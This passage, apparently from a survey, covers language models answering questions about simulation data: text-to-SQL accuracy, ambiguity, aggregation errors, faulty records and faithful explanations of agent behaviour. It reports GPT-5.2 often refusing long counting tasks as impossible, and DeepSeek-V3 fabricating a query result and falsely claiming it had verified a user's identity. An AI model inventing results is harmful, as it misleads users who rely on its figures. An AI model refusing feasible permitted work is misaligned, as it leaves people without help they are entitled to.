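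Several of the mistakes it prevented would be easy to make with a simulation. One table recorded the stock of every product in every shop once a day. Models given only the schema often added up all the days and got about 1,000 times the right figure. They could make the same mistake with a simulation that saves each school's enrolment every day. The retail data ended on 31 December 2009, so when a question mentioned "last quarter", the models counted back from today's date and found nothing. A simulated town has its own calendar, which may run through 2035 or from day 1 to day 365, and a model can't work out the current simulated date from column names.

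Rumiantsau and Fokeev work at Cube, a company that sells semantic-layer software, so they have an interest in the result. The person who wrote the definitions knew the dataset, though not the final wording of the questions. A Claude model graded the answers from both versions by the same rules, so any bias in its grading should affect the comparison less than the individual scores.

Research without that commercial interest supports the same conclusion. Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite results from BIRD, a widely used text-to-SQL benchmark, where adding one sentence of background knowledge about what the data mean to each question raised GPT-4's accuracy from 34.88% to 54.89%. It also raised human experts' accuracy from 72.37% to 92.96%.

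More description does not always help, though. *BIRD-Persona* (Hill, Chorasiya and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, mostly from 2025, with three versions of the schema. Average accuracy was 70.4% with the bare table definitions, 69.1% with added statistics and example values, and 68.9% with further descriptions written by a language model. The two studies' results may differ because Rumiantsau and Fokeev supplied rules that the database did not contain, while Hill and colleagues mostly summarised what was already there.

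The model also doesn't have to follow a written document, and about 30% of the answers were still wrong with it. Many of the remaining errors involved percentiles, correlations and other calculations that the document didn't define. Some semantic layers are instead programs in which the model chooses from a list of defined measures, and the software writes the SQL and rejects any other request. Rumiantsau and Fokeev did not test this kind, but they cite a 2026 benchmark by dbt Labs, another vendor. When such a system failed in that benchmark, it typically refused to answer, while models that wrote their own SQL presented wrong numbers as correct. For a simulation interface, a refusal is better than a wrong number because the user knows that the answer is missing.

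### Questions with more than one reading

Even with definitions, a question can be ambiguous because users leave out details. "How many pupils are in Grade 3 at Hill Road?" could mean pupils enrolled or pupils attending, either on the current day of the simulation or at the start of the school year.

Everyday wording makes text-to-SQL much less accurate. Hill and colleagues rewrote about 1,500 questions twice, once in ordinary business language and once in technical language that named the tables and columns and spelled out details such as how to treat ties and missing values. The models' SQL was correct for 56.1% of the everyday versions and 88.9% of the technical ones. People who use a conversational interface because they can't program will mostly use everyday wording.

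The obvious remedy is for the model to ask what the user means. Hu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Asking but Missing*, examined how well models do this. Their models wrote programs for pandas, a Python library for working with tables, instead of SQL. One example question was which districts had the most withdrawals, where "most" could mean the largest number of withdrawals or the largest total amount of money. Each model first listed what was unclear and asked about it. A second model, which was given the correct program, answered those questions, and the first model then wrote its code.

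Accuracy rose for all twelve models, from 72.4% to 81.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 37.9% to 66.4% for GPT-5.4-mini. The gain would probably be smaller with real users, who can misunderstand a question or not know the answer.

Hu and colleagues studied four models in detail and traced 38.6% to 72.2% of each model's remaining failures to a choice the model never asked about. For example, a model might ask sensibly about ties and missing values but assume that "most" meant the number of withdrawals. In the cases that still failed, the models raised 79.5% of the necessary choices when the input contained a hint of them, but only 52.5% when it didn't.

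The models did considerably better with a checklist of what to consider: which data the question refers to, which records to include, how to do the calculation, what form the result should take, and how to handle missing or empty data. GPT-5.4-mini scored 48.4% when it could ask anything and 66.4% with the checklist.

An interface that asked two or three questions before every reply would soon annoy its users. For small ambiguities, the model could answer immediately and state its assumption, as in "44 pupils were enrolled on day 120". The user could then see the assumption and correct it, which a bare "44" would not allow.

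Follow-up questions such as "And Grade 4?" make sense only with the earlier conversation, which may contain mistakes. If the first query used the wrong school, the later ones may well use it too. Moore and colleagues tested five older models on chains of increasingly complex questions. When the models could see the earlier questions and queries, they generally made fewer new kinds of error but were more likely to repeat errors from earlier in the chain. Average accuracy hardly changed, at 38.3% without the history and 37.6% with it.

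### Results that the database never returned

A model can also write a good query and then make up the result. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Text-to-SQL*, observed this in conversations between models and databases. In one case, a user of a bowling database had not given their player number, so DeepSeek-V3 wrote a query to look it up. Instead of waiting for the database to return the real result, 8, it made up the number 14 and said it had verified the user's identity.

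Sun and colleagues counted how often a model wrote a query and then immediately made up the result. The rate was 44.28% for DeepSeek-V3, 26.15% for OmniSQL-32B, around 10% for several others and 0.09% for GPT-4o. They suspect that training taught some models to solve problems step by step and write out each intermediate result, which causes problems when the result has to come from outside the model. These models are now old, so the rates may be a poor guide to current ones.

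The surrounding program can prevent the model from making up query results, even without a better model. It can stop the model's output as soon as a query is complete, run the query, and insert the real result before the model continues. It can also show the user the value directly from the database, so if the model made up 14 when the true value was 8, the user would see both numbers.

### When a query finds nothing

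An empty result can mean that nothing happened, but the database returns the same result in several other cases. The identifier may be invented, as with BOND-1, or the query may use the wrong spelling or code for a value. The query may also search for a period that the simulation never covered or a kind of event that it doesn't log.

A query that matches no records can still return a row. No station is named BOND-1, so a query that lists its defects returns no rows, but a query that counts them returns one row containing 0. A program that checks only for missing rows would pass that 0 to the model, which would then report zero defects at a station that doesn't exist.

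A safer interface would treat both kinds of result as a reason to investigate. It can first confirm that the agent exists and that the dates fall within the run, then run a broader query. For the bonding station, it could count that week's inspections. If there were 200 inspections and no defects, "no defects" is a sound answer. If the query finds no inspections either, the interface should reply that it found no inspection records for the station, not that the station had no defects. If the simulation doesn't log defects, the interface should report that.

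Developers have to specify how programs should handle empty results, missing values and similar cases, because users rarely will. Hu and colleagues compared programs written by three models with the correct versions and found 171 differences in how they handled such cases. For 81.3% of these differences, nothing in the question, schema or background information indicated what the program should do.

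There is little evidence on how well models report that no matching records exist. Once Chethan's tools accepted only valid identifiers, none of the 72 queries returned an empty result, so the experiment didn't test whether the model would correctly describe a real lack of defects.

### How accurate text-to-SQL is in late 2026

Published scores vary widely. XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* is a benchmark built from the databases of real organisations, many with more than 1,000 columns. On its main version, which has 547 questions, the best system had reached 90.31% by May 2026, while a basic system using GPT-4o scores 12.98%.

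Much of the improvement comes from the software around the model. Three systems on the list use Claude Sonnet 4, and they score 25.78%, 38.39% and 61.43%. A developer can therefore improve accuracy a lot without changing models, and knowing only which model an interface uses is little help in predicting its accuracy.

Results are far worse on BEAVER, which draws its questions from companies' own data warehouses. *NIFT-SQL* (2026) reported in November that the best systems reach 10.8% accuracy with GPT-5.2. Specifying which tables and columns to use roughly doubles their accuracy, so finding the right data is a large part of the difficulty. OpenAI's newer models may do better. Part of the gap between the benchmarks may also exist because XLANG Lab has published its questions and correct results, so developers can tune their systems to them.

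The answers that benchmarks treat as correct are unreliable. Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, audited two benchmarks and found errors in 52.8% of the examples from a smaller version of BIRD and 62.8% of those from Spider 2.0. A system can lose points for a correct query or gain them for a wrong one, so its score may not match the share of its answers that are right. The Hill, Hu and Moore studies all used questions derived from BIRD, so the same flaws may affect their scores. Their comparisons between conditions are more reliable because every condition used the same questions.

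A simulation's database could be easier to query than either benchmark. The modeller decides what to store and can name the columns clearly, and a population table may have only 11 or 25 columns. But these databases can also grow complicated. Chethan's factories had only a handful of stations but filled more than 40 tables. For common questions, such as the number of pupils in a grade, a developer can avoid most of the risk by writing the query once, testing it and offering it as a tool. The model then supplies only the school and the grade, and a program can check both against a list. The model writes its own SQL only for questions that no tool covers.

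## Counting, adding and comparing across records

The invented school's record lists the number of pupils in each of six grades but not their sum. Checking a reply that Grade 3 has 44 pupils means comparing it with the stored entry, but checking a total requires adding the six numbers again.

Recomputing a number from the records involves choices, such as which records to include, how to handle gaps and what to divide by. A checker who makes the same bad choice as the model will get the same wrong number and may take the match as confirmation.

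### Two correct totals for one question

Gürcan and colleagues give the number of pupils "between Grade 2 and Grade 5" as an example of an aggregate. The phrase could include or exclude the end grades. At the invented Hill Road school, Grades 2 to 5 have 38, 44, 36 and 40 pupils. The first query below includes Grades 2 and 5 and returns 158. The second counts only Grades 3 and 4 and returns 80.

```sql
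SELECT SUM(pupils) FROM enrolment
WHERE school_id = 'SCH-017' AND grade BETWEEN 2 AND 5;

SELECT SUM(pupils) FROM enrolment
WHERE school_id = 'SCH-017' AND grade > 2 AND grade < 5;
```

Each sum is correct for its reading of "between Grades 2 and 5", so rerunning the queries can't show which reading the user meant. SQL's BETWEEN includes both ends, so a model that copies the user's word into its query will get 158. Most users probably mean to include both grades, but the model would then be right because it matched a word, not because it worked out what the user meant. As with other ambiguous questions, the reply can state the reading it used, as in "158 pupils in Grades 2, 3, 4 and 5".

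### How reading errors build up

A language model can compute a total by reading all the records in its prompt and adding the values itself, or by writing a query or short program that adds them. The first method needs no database and usually works for four grades. It becomes less reliable as the number of records grows, because one misread value is normally enough to make the total wrong.

Suppose the model reads each value correctly with probability p, independently of the others. It then reads all n values correctly with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.99, the chances are as follows.

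| Values in the total | Chance that all are right |
|---|---|
| 4 | 96.1% |
| 20 | 81.8% |
| 100 | 36.6% |
| 500 | 0.7% |

A model that misreads one value in 100 reads all 100 values in a set correctly only about 37% of the time. To do so 99% of the time, it could misread only about one value in 10,000.

The 37% figure assumes that mistakes are independent, which isn't always true. Yang and colleagues, for example, saw a model leave out the same row at every recheck. A model that misreads a column heading may also get every value in that column wrong. When mistakes cluster like this, fewer totals are affected. If a model gets either all 100 values in a set right or all of them wrong, and is right on 99% of values overall, then 99% of its totals are right too. If it instead misreads exactly one value in every set of 100, its accuracy per value is the same, but every total is wrong. The share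 of correct totals could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 99%.

The calculation also assumes that p stays the same as the input grows, and it leaves out mistakes in the addition. In the other direction, some errors cancel, so a model that swaps the numbers for Grades 3 and 4 will still report 158.

A misread value is less likely to change a comparison than a total. Grade 4 is the smallest grade at Hill Road, with 36 pupils, and Grade 2 is next with 38. If the model misreads Grade 3's 44 as 40, every total that includes Grade 3 is wrong, but Grade 4 is still the smallest. If it misreads Grade 4's 36 as 39, the answer changes to Grade 2. A comparison is therefore safer when the two leading values are further apart, and the reply can show the gap by giving both numbers.

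### Counting in long texts

*OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models count and compare across long inputs. The synthetic half of the benchmark strings together hundreds or thousands of short texts, such as news items and app reviews, each with a date and a user identifier. The model might have to find the most common category, count the items in it, or determine whether it became more frequent after a certain date. No single item is hard to classify, but the model has to use nearly all of them.

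The scores include partial credit for wrong numbers, calculated as 0.75 to the power of the error. If the right answer is 158, a reply of 157 scores 0.75 and a reply of 155 scores 0.42. The share of exactly correct numbers is therefore lower than the scores. The table gives results for five of the models at three input lengths, measured in tokens.

| Model | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
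| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 56.8 | 25.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 |

Some of the decline comes from models not answering. With inputs of 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached its output limit while still reasoning on 64% of the questions, and Gemini 3 Pro did so on 45%. GPT-5.2 often refused, calling the task impossible or impractical. It attempted only 32% of the questions at that length and got 52.8% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% of those right. GPT-5.2 therefore scored lower, but it gave wrong answers to only about 15% of all the questions, compared with about 46% for GPT-5.

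Unlike these texts, simulation records already state each agent's category. A pupil's row gives the grade, so the model doesn't have to infer it. Bertsch and colleagues tested how much this helps by writing the correct category beside every item. The scores of four models rose by between 0.8 and 10.9 points. Most of the difficulty remained, because the main problem was finding the relevant items and keeping count of them. Putting tidy records in the prompt doesn't remove that problem.

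The benchmark's other half uses transcripts of a Dungeons & Dragons show, with questions such as how many dice rolls an episode contains. Here Bertsch and colleagues also let GPT-5 search and run code for up to five steps. It scored about 16 points lower than when it read the whole episode. Text search returns the passages that best match the search words, and a count goes wrong if even one relevant passage is missing. A database query avoids this problem because it returns every row that meets its conditions.

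Google and OpenAI have since replaced the newest models in these tests, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, so current models may score much higher. Some replacements may not, though, since GPT-5.2 scored lower than GPT-5.

### Totals from a simulated world

The RIKER benchmark is closer to a simulation interface. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, Roig (2025) fills a database with invented people, properties and companies, then uses templates to turn it into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. The same people appear consistently across all three, so a question can span many documents. Because the database exists before the documents do, Roig knows every correct answer and needs no human or model to grade the replies.

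The models had all the documents in the prompt. Some questions, such as what the rent was in one lease, needed a single document. Others required aggregating across documents, such as finding the total rent across a landlord's leases or which of two landlords had more leases. The table shows the percentages that two of the stronger models got right.

| Input length | Documents | Qwen3-235B: one document | Qwen3-235B: aggregates | Qwen3-Next-80B: one document | Qwen3-Next-80B: aggregates |
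|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 110 | 85.2% | 95.5% | 91.4% | 92.6% |
| 128,000 tokens | 369 | 92.3% | 75.5% | 94.0% | 80.8% |
| 200,000 tokens | 637 | 83.5% | 55.5% | 88.8% | 59.6% |

At the shortest length, both models did better on aggregates than on single facts. This comparison covers only 110 questions, but it suggests that aggregates aren't always harder. As the number of documents grew, accuracy on aggregates fell sharply, while accuracy on single facts changed far less. The accuracy of weaker models fell further. Llama-3.1-405B got 70.5% of the aggregates right at 32,000 tokens and 26.6% at 128,000.

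All the models RIKER tested have downloadable weights, so it gives no scores for GPT, Claude or Gemini. The broader pattern also appears in another benchmark. *LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 models on real documents and found that the length of text a model can use well is typically shorter than its maker advertises.

Roig calculated the correct aggregates for the answer key by running SQL on the database, and the models then tried to recover the same numbers from text. This suggests a better method for simulations. A simulation already has the database, so an interface can query it directly, which is easier than turning the records into text for a model to count.

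### Errors in the addition itself

A model that has read every value correctly can still make mistakes when adding them. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked six models from 2024 and 2025 to add two random numbers of equal length, with 100 problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Every model became less accurate as the numbers got longer, and at 20 digits most already made a noticeable number of mistakes.

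Two kinds of mistake account for 62.9% of GPT-5's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In one, the model misaligns the digits, so that it adds tens to hundreds. In the other, it carries a 1 from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from a column that adds up to 10.

These results give some evidence on the independence assumption. The carrying errors largely fit the formula from the reading example. If a sum has n columns prone to such an error, and the model makes one in each with probability p, its chance of avoiding them all is about (1 − p)ⁿ. The sideways shifts follow a different pattern. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three, and it was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. An error with such a cause will recur on similar problems.

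Simulations rarely produce 20-digit numbers. Hill Road's total has three digits, and even Epicast's population has nine. The number of additions is a more relevant difficulty. Bie and colleagues added two numbers at a time, while a town's total may involve hundreds. Adding 100 numbers takes 99 additions, and any of them could introduce an error.

Gemini 2.5 Pro made far fewer errors when it could run code, usually a short Python script. The remaining errors occurred when it didn't run code or miscopied the result. The program that calls the model can prevent both by requiring a calculation for every total and inserting the computed number into the reply, so that the model doesn't have to copy it.

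### Leaving the sum to a program

Song, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models*, compared reading, precomputed totals and code on the same kind of records. They turned 174 record sequences from Oolong into decisions between two options. For example, the model had to either act immediately or keep monitoring, depending on whether more than 100 different users had reported an error.

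Of the 174 sequences, 80 were too long for the models to read, so the 94 that fit give the fairer comparison. With whichever prompt worked best, Qwen 3.6 decided correctly on 57.4% of these after reading all the records, and Gemma 4 on 79.8%. Guessing between two options would score about 50%. When the models instead received a precomputed estimate of the aggregate, they scored 96.8% and 100%, respectively.

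Writing code worked even better. Qwen and Gemma wrote Python programs for 1,200 tasks, and both got every answer right. This took more output, an average of 1,260 tokens per task for Qwen and 209 for Gemma, compared with about 2 for a model that received the aggregate and only had to state its decision. For a user waiting for one number, an exact answer is usually worth the extra tokens.

The precomputed estimates came from HyperLogLog, an established method for estimating how many different items a long list contains. It converts each identifier into a fixed but random-looking number, which determines one of 2,048 small counters and a value for it. Each counter keeps the highest value it has received. High values are rare, so high counters indicate many different items. If the same person appears again, the same counter receives the same value and doesn't change, so the method doesn't count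 anyone twice.

With m counters, the typical error is about 1.04/√m, or 2.3% for 2,048 counters. Those 2,048 counters take up 2 kilobytes however long the list is, and two sets of counters can be merged by keeping the higher value in each position. A very large simulation could use this to track how many different people visited a hospital without storing every visit. If the true number were 50,000, the estimate would typically be off by about 1,150, so the number should be labelled as an estimate in the reply. If the full log is in a database, an exact count is better.

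Storing a total, exact or estimated, turns an aggregate question into a lookup, but the total can go out of date. If a pupil moves from Hill Road to another school and the program updates the grades but not the stored total, the two no longer match. Recomputing common totals after each time step prevents this but adds to the running time.

A model given the right number can still draw the wrong conclusion. With exact aggregates on the full set of 3,969 tasks, Gemma made every decision correctly, but Qwen got 7% wrong. Song and colleagues also replaced the aggregates with false ones that should reverse the decision. Qwen followed the false number in 92.8% of the tasks and Gemma in all of them. An interface depends on this behaviour, since a grounded answer should change with its data, but it also means that the model is unlikely to catch a mistake in the calculation that produced the number.

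Their tasks specified what to calculate, and models do much worse when they have to work that out for themselves. In *SLEUTHBENCH*, Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues (2026) took public tables of 1,000 rows, planted a known pattern in each and asked models to find it with Python. Some questions were about how one column affects another, such as which feature raises the outcome up to a certain value and then lowers it. A simulation user might similarly ask how distance to school relates to attendance.

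Six models from 2026 answered 41.9% of these questions correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 71.9%, Claude Fable 5 45.3% and Claude Sonnet 5 18.8%. With technical wording, 51.0% of answers were correct, but everyday business wording lowered that to 32.8%. Code that ran without errors could still test the wrong column or use the wrong kind of comparison.

Precomputed summaries also helped. Jia and colleagues gave the models statistics for each table, including correlations and the fitted effect of each column on the outcome. Accuracy rose from 41.9% to 68.0%, and most of the gap between everyday and technical wording disappeared. A developer could produce similar summaries at the end of each run, so that the model chooses among existing results instead of designing an analysis mid-conversation.

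### Mistakes that a program repeats exactly

Doing the sum in code removes errors in reading and adding, but not mistakes in the instructions, which a computer carries out the same way every time. The following examples are invented, but each can happen in an ordinary database without producing an error message.

**Wrong filters.** Suppose a town's database keeps a row for each pupil, including those who have moved away. A query that counts the Grade 3 rows at Hill Road might return 47, although only 44 pupils remain. Date errors are subtler. If the event log records the time of day, a search between 1 March and 31 March may stop at the start of the 31st and omit that day's events.

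A query that counts rows can count the same person more than once. If 20 Grade 3 pupils take the bus to school and back, the log holds 40 bus trips for the day, and the query will return 40 pupils. Counting distinct identifiers fixes this only if no two people share one. The person identifiers in the data from Torre and colleagues repeat from one household to the next, so all the pupils who are person 3 in their own homes would count as one.

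Counts of distinct people can't simply be added. If 30 residents visited the library on Monday and 25 on Tuesday, the number of distinct visitors over the two days could be anything from 30 to 55. The daily totals can't narrow this range, so the query has to use the records of individual visits.

**Missing values.** If the entry for Grade 5 is empty, SQL's SUM skips it and returns 118 for Grades 2 to 5 instead of 158. SQL's average also skips it and returns 118 / 3, or 39.3, which happens to be close to the true 39.5. A program that divides 118 by all four grades gets 29.5. If the modeller marked the missing entry with −1, the sum is 117.

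**A model can use the wrong denominator.** The 20 bus users are 45% of Grade 3 but 8% of the whole school, and a model asked for "the share of pupils who take the bus" could give either number. Averaging percentages can also give the wrong share when groups differ in size. Suppose one school has 200 pupils, of whom 10% take the bus, and another has 50, of whom 60% do. The average of the two percentages is 35%, but only 50 of the 250 pupils, or 20%, take the bus. An average over repeated simulation runs has a different denominator, the number of runs.

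Computing a number in two different ways is a more useful check than running the same query twice, which catches none of these mistakes. For Hill Road, a program could add all six grades, which gives 238, and separately count the children in the population table whose main activity takes place in that building. The two queries use different tables, so they are less likely to share a mistake. The interface could require the results to agree before it marks the total as checked. Reporting how many entries went into a sum also helps, since "118, from three entries" would alert a user who had asked about four grades.

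### Faulty records

Even a correct query gives a misleading total if the records are faulty. Simulated data can contain errors from the statistics a modeller starts with, and a bug in the simulation can add more.

In *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied tables with missing values, wrong values, outliers, inconsistent formats and contradictions. Human reviewers found the faults that affected each of 154 questions. They corrected a value if the rest of the table showed what it should have been, and otherwise removed the row. Three models, Qwen Plus, MiniMax-M2.5 and GPT-5 Mini, then answered the questions using the original table, a table with the faults marked, and the repaired table.

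When the models could run code, they scored between 39.0 and 59.1 percentage points higher on tables with the faults repaired than on tables with the faults marked. Marking the faults made only a small, statistically unclear difference compared with the original tables. The models therefore handled faults poorly even when the exact locations were marked, so a warning such as "this record may contain errors" is unlikely to be enough.

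The order of the rows also affected whether models found the faults. Zhang and colleagues moved the faulty rows without changing anything else. Models that inspected the table without code found the complete set in 43.9% to 61.1% of cases when the rows were near the top, and in 59.4% to 72.8% when they were near the bottom. Inspecting five shuffled copies of the table and then following explicit instructions for repairs raised final accuracy by 3.8 to 18.5 points across five models, but required five extra model calls.

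Jia and colleagues got better results on data faults. With Python, their six models answered 83.8% of the questions about data quality correctly, and scores ranged only from 77.6% to 86.8%. Newer models may explain part of the difference, but the questions also contained more hints. One question included the hint that a yes-or-no column marked some records for review, and the model had to name the column. A model that can find a fault after such a hint may still miss it when a user asks only for a total.

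Repairing a simulation's data can also make answers about the run inaccurate. If a bug gives a simulated resident an age of 140, the value is unrealistic but accurately records what the simulation used in its calculations. An interface that silently corrects the age will report an average that doesn't match the record. Removing the row has a similar effect, and it also leaves everything the row should have contributed out of any total.

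The interface can avoid this by calculating from the record as it stands and naming the entry in doubt. If the record is missing something, the reply should include that. For Hill Road with the Grade 5 entry missing, a good reply would be "There are 118 pupils in Grades 2 to 4. The record has no number for Grade 5."

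## Summaries of a simulation and explanations of why agents acted

A user who asks the invented Hill Road school "What does enrolment look like?" expects a few sentences, so the model must choose what to include as well as get the numbers right. Suppose it replies, "Hill Road has 238 pupils. Grade 2 is the smallest grade, and Grade 4 is small too because young families have left the area."

The total is correct. The statement about Grade 2 is false because Grade 4 is smaller, and a program could catch this by comparing the two entries. The statement about young families gives a cause that the record doesn't support, but comparing numbers wouldn't reveal this because the record has no entry about families moving.

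A summary can also mislead when every statement in it is true, if it leaves out something that would change the reader's conclusion.

### True summaries that mislead

A correct total can encourage a policy that makes matters worse for the people most at risk. *Broadening Access to Simulations for End-Users via Large Language Models* (Giabbanelli, Padilla and Agrawal, 2024) gives an example, with illustrative figures, in which a user asks how a new zoning policy would affect the number of fast-food outlets. One reply is that there will be 8.52% fewer. Another, based on the same simulation, is that the number will fall by 16.2% in affluent neighbourhoods and rise by 8.2% in deprived ones, where residents already have a higher risk of obesity.

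The total hides the rise because it is a weighted average. If every neighbourhood is either affluent or deprived, and a is the share of outlets that start in affluent ones, then:

−16.2a + 8.2(1 − a) = −8.52

This gives a ≈ 0.685. For a city with 1,000 outlets, the numbers would be as follows.

| Neighbourhoods | Outlets before | Outlets after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affluent | 685 | 574 | −16.2% |
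| Deprived | 315 | 341 | +8.2% |
| All | 1,000 | 915 | −8.5% |

Users may not think to ask for the breakdown. Giabbanelli and colleagues cite experiments by Ehrlinger and Eibach in which people working with a simulation paid too little attention to unintended consequences unless they had learned that its variables affect one another. Reporting the effect on every variable would overwhelm the reader, so Giabbanelli and colleagues recommend a compromise that includes mentioning any difference in outcomes between demographic groups, such as income or age groups.

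A program could calculate the change for each group and require the reply to mention any group that moves in the opposite direction to the total. The developer would first have to specify which variables are outcomes and which describe groups. Checking every possible group would produce false alarms, because Epicast's 25 attributes can be paired in 300 ways and some small groups will move against the total by chance. A short list of groups, chosen in advance and compared over several runs, would be more useful.

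According to the fuller zoning reply, residents of deprived neighbourhoods have a higher risk of obesity "due to over-exposure to unhealthy foods". A simulation that only counts outlets can't support that claim. Giabbanelli and colleagues recognise that replies mix simulation results with the language model's own knowledge, and that a reply without any outside knowledge may lack context. An interface can include such context if it labels it as coming from outside the simulation.

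Giabbanelli and colleagues recommend automatic entailment tests, which check whether one text follows from another. Testing whether the reply follows from the simulation's results can catch false and unsupported statements, but it would pass "8.52% fewer outlets", which omits the rise in deprived neighbourhoods. They describe the reverse test, whether the results follow from the reply, which can catch this omission because nobody could infer the rise from the total. A strict version would fail every summary, since all summaries leave something out, so the developer needs a list of the results that must appear.

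### Why did this pupil drop out?

An explanation can also go wrong by citing a true fact that had nothing to do with what happened. Gürcan and colleagues demonstrate the Twinner with a scenario about school dropouts in Kragerø, Norway. Pupils attend their nearest school, and those in rural areas without a high school nearby have to travel to one in town. A pupil who misses more than 10 consecutive school days counts as a dropout. The demonstration is set up so that all the rural pupils drop out.

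A user can ask one of these pupils why they dropped out and, according to Gürcan and colleagues, get an answer "grounded in the agent's synthetic profile and local context". The paper gives no example, so suppose the pupil replies, "I had lost my motivation." This would be a plausible answer from a real teenager, but it is wrong about the simulation, where the pupil dropped out because the demonstration makes every rural pupil drop out.

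A detailed profile can make a wrong explanation harder to catch. The Twinner's synthetic population draws on a European survey with variables such as economic status and self-perceived health. If a pupil's profile included poor health, the reply "I was often ill" would match it, and a checker who found the entry might accept the explanation. A long journey to school would be an even more convincing explanation, because it is part of the scenario. The checker therefore has to confirm that the fact is in the record and that the program used it to produce the event.

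One way to find out is to change the fact and rerun the simulation. If the pupil is more motivated but still lives in a rural area, the pupil still drops out. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) describes a related test, simulatability, which measures how well an explanation helps an observer predict behaviour in new situations. In that paper, the observer is a language model scored on the accuracy of its predictions. An observer who believed the answer about motivation would predict that highly motivated rural pupils stay in school, and would be wrong about all of them.

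The answer "I missed more than 10 school days in a row" would be correct but not very informative, because the simulation defines a dropout that way. A full answer would add that the demonstration applies this outcome to every rural pupil. The Twinner's prompt doesn't have to include the demonstration's settings, so even a careful model might lack the information to give the full answer.

### Selecting beliefs and goals from a log

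An agent's action is easier to explain if the program records the reasons for it when the agent acts. Some simulations use belief-desire-intention agents, which choose their actions based on explicit goals and beliefs about the world. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) describes how Harbers and colleagues use a log of these beliefs and goals to explain what an agent did.

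Suppose a simulated pupil wants to reach school by 8:30, believes that the bus isn't running and asks a parent for a lift. The explanation would take four steps:

1. The program logs the action together with the pupil's beliefs and active goals at that moment.
2. When a user asks about the lift, the program finds that action in the log.
3. An algorithm selects the beliefs and goals that help explain it. It might keep the belief about the bus and leave out the obvious goal of attending school.
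4. A template or language model turns the selection into a sentence, such as "I asked for a lift because the bus wasn't running."

The language model only words the explanation, so a checker can compare the sentence with the logged belief. But the log must contain everything that determined the choice. Suppose one rule has pupils ask for a lift when there is no bus, another has them stay at home when it rains, and the program follows the first rule that applies. On a rainy day without a bus, the order of the rules determines what the pupil does. A log of beliefs and goals would omit this order unless the developer also recorded it.

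Many simulation agents have no beliefs or goals to log. Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer's *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Agent Behavior* draws on Malle's psychological account, which says that people explain unintentional behaviour by its causes and intentional behaviour by the person's reasons. Hearing an alarm, for example, is a cause of waking up. The Twinner's rural pupils don't decide to drop out. Something in the program causes it, and the pupils have no reasons of their own. A language model that has to speak as a pupil may still invent a reason.

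For these agents, the program can log the rule it applied and the values it tested. A dropout entry might record 11 consecutive days of absence, a limit of 10 and the demonstration setting for rural pupils. The interface could then report the cause without inferring it from the pupil's profile.

### Describing behaviour through a learned model

Some agents have no readable rules, for example because a neural network chooses their actions. In *Understanding Your Agent*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) explain such agents by training a simpler model to imitate them. They tested the method in a simulated search and rescue across 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims.

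One way to explain an agent's actions starts with training a decision tree to choose the same actions as the agent. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a room contains rubble, that ends in an action. To explain one action, a program follows the tree from the first test to that action and lists the result of each test. It converts this list, called a decision path, into text and gives it to a language model with a description of the environment and some examples, and the language model writes the explanation.

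The test included agents that cleared rubble or treated victims as soon as they found them, agents that explored every room first, and agents that followed a fixed route and ignored rubble and victims. The table shows how often the explanation identified the agent's strategy. Each result for the first two strategies comes from 20 cases in which both would lead to the same immediate action.

| Agent's behaviour | With the decision path | With a sample of past actions | With neither |
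|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on discoveries at once | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Explores every room first | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Follows a fixed route | 80% | 5% | 0% |

Without the decision path, the language model usually explained the agent's actions as immediate responses to its discoveries. These explanations were often right when the agent did respond immediately, which is sensible in a rescue, but almost always wrong when it didn't. An interface that explains why a simulated pupil dropped out of school could make the same mistake if it relies on how real pupils would behave.

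The experiment also shows a weakness in judging explanations by their predictions. For agents on a fixed route, the language model correctly predicted the next action about 65% of the time from a sample of past actions, but never identified why the agent took it. The agents moved north and south in a regular pattern, which was enough to predict the next move. A better test would use situations where different explanations lead to different predictions.

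User ratings were no substitute for checking the explanations for accuracy. Forty participants gave 1,106 responses comparing pairs of explanations. They preferred explanations based on decision paths to those based on past actions, and did not prefer a human expert's explanations to those based on decision paths. About half of the explanations based on past actions contained invented facts or reasoning, but this did not significantly affect participants' preferences. They may not have noticed the inventions, or may have found the explanations helpful anyway.

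These results come from 2023, and current language models may need less help. A lasting limitation is that the tree only imitates the agent. A program can check that the tree chooses the same action as the agent, but the agent might have chosen it for a different reason. If the simulation already has written rules, logging those is better than training a tree to approximate them.

A newer method simulates what would have happened under different conditions, so it doesn't rely only on past behaviour. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) combines these simulations with a language model to explain agents in settings such as autonomous driving. The researchers report that perceived correctness rose by at least 7.7% across all the models they tested, and that accuracy in predicting agents' goals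 rose by 23% for four of them. Accuracy in predicting actions was about the same as with other methods. The result for goals is more useful here because an explanation can seem correct when it is wrong.

### Letting a planner compute the explanation

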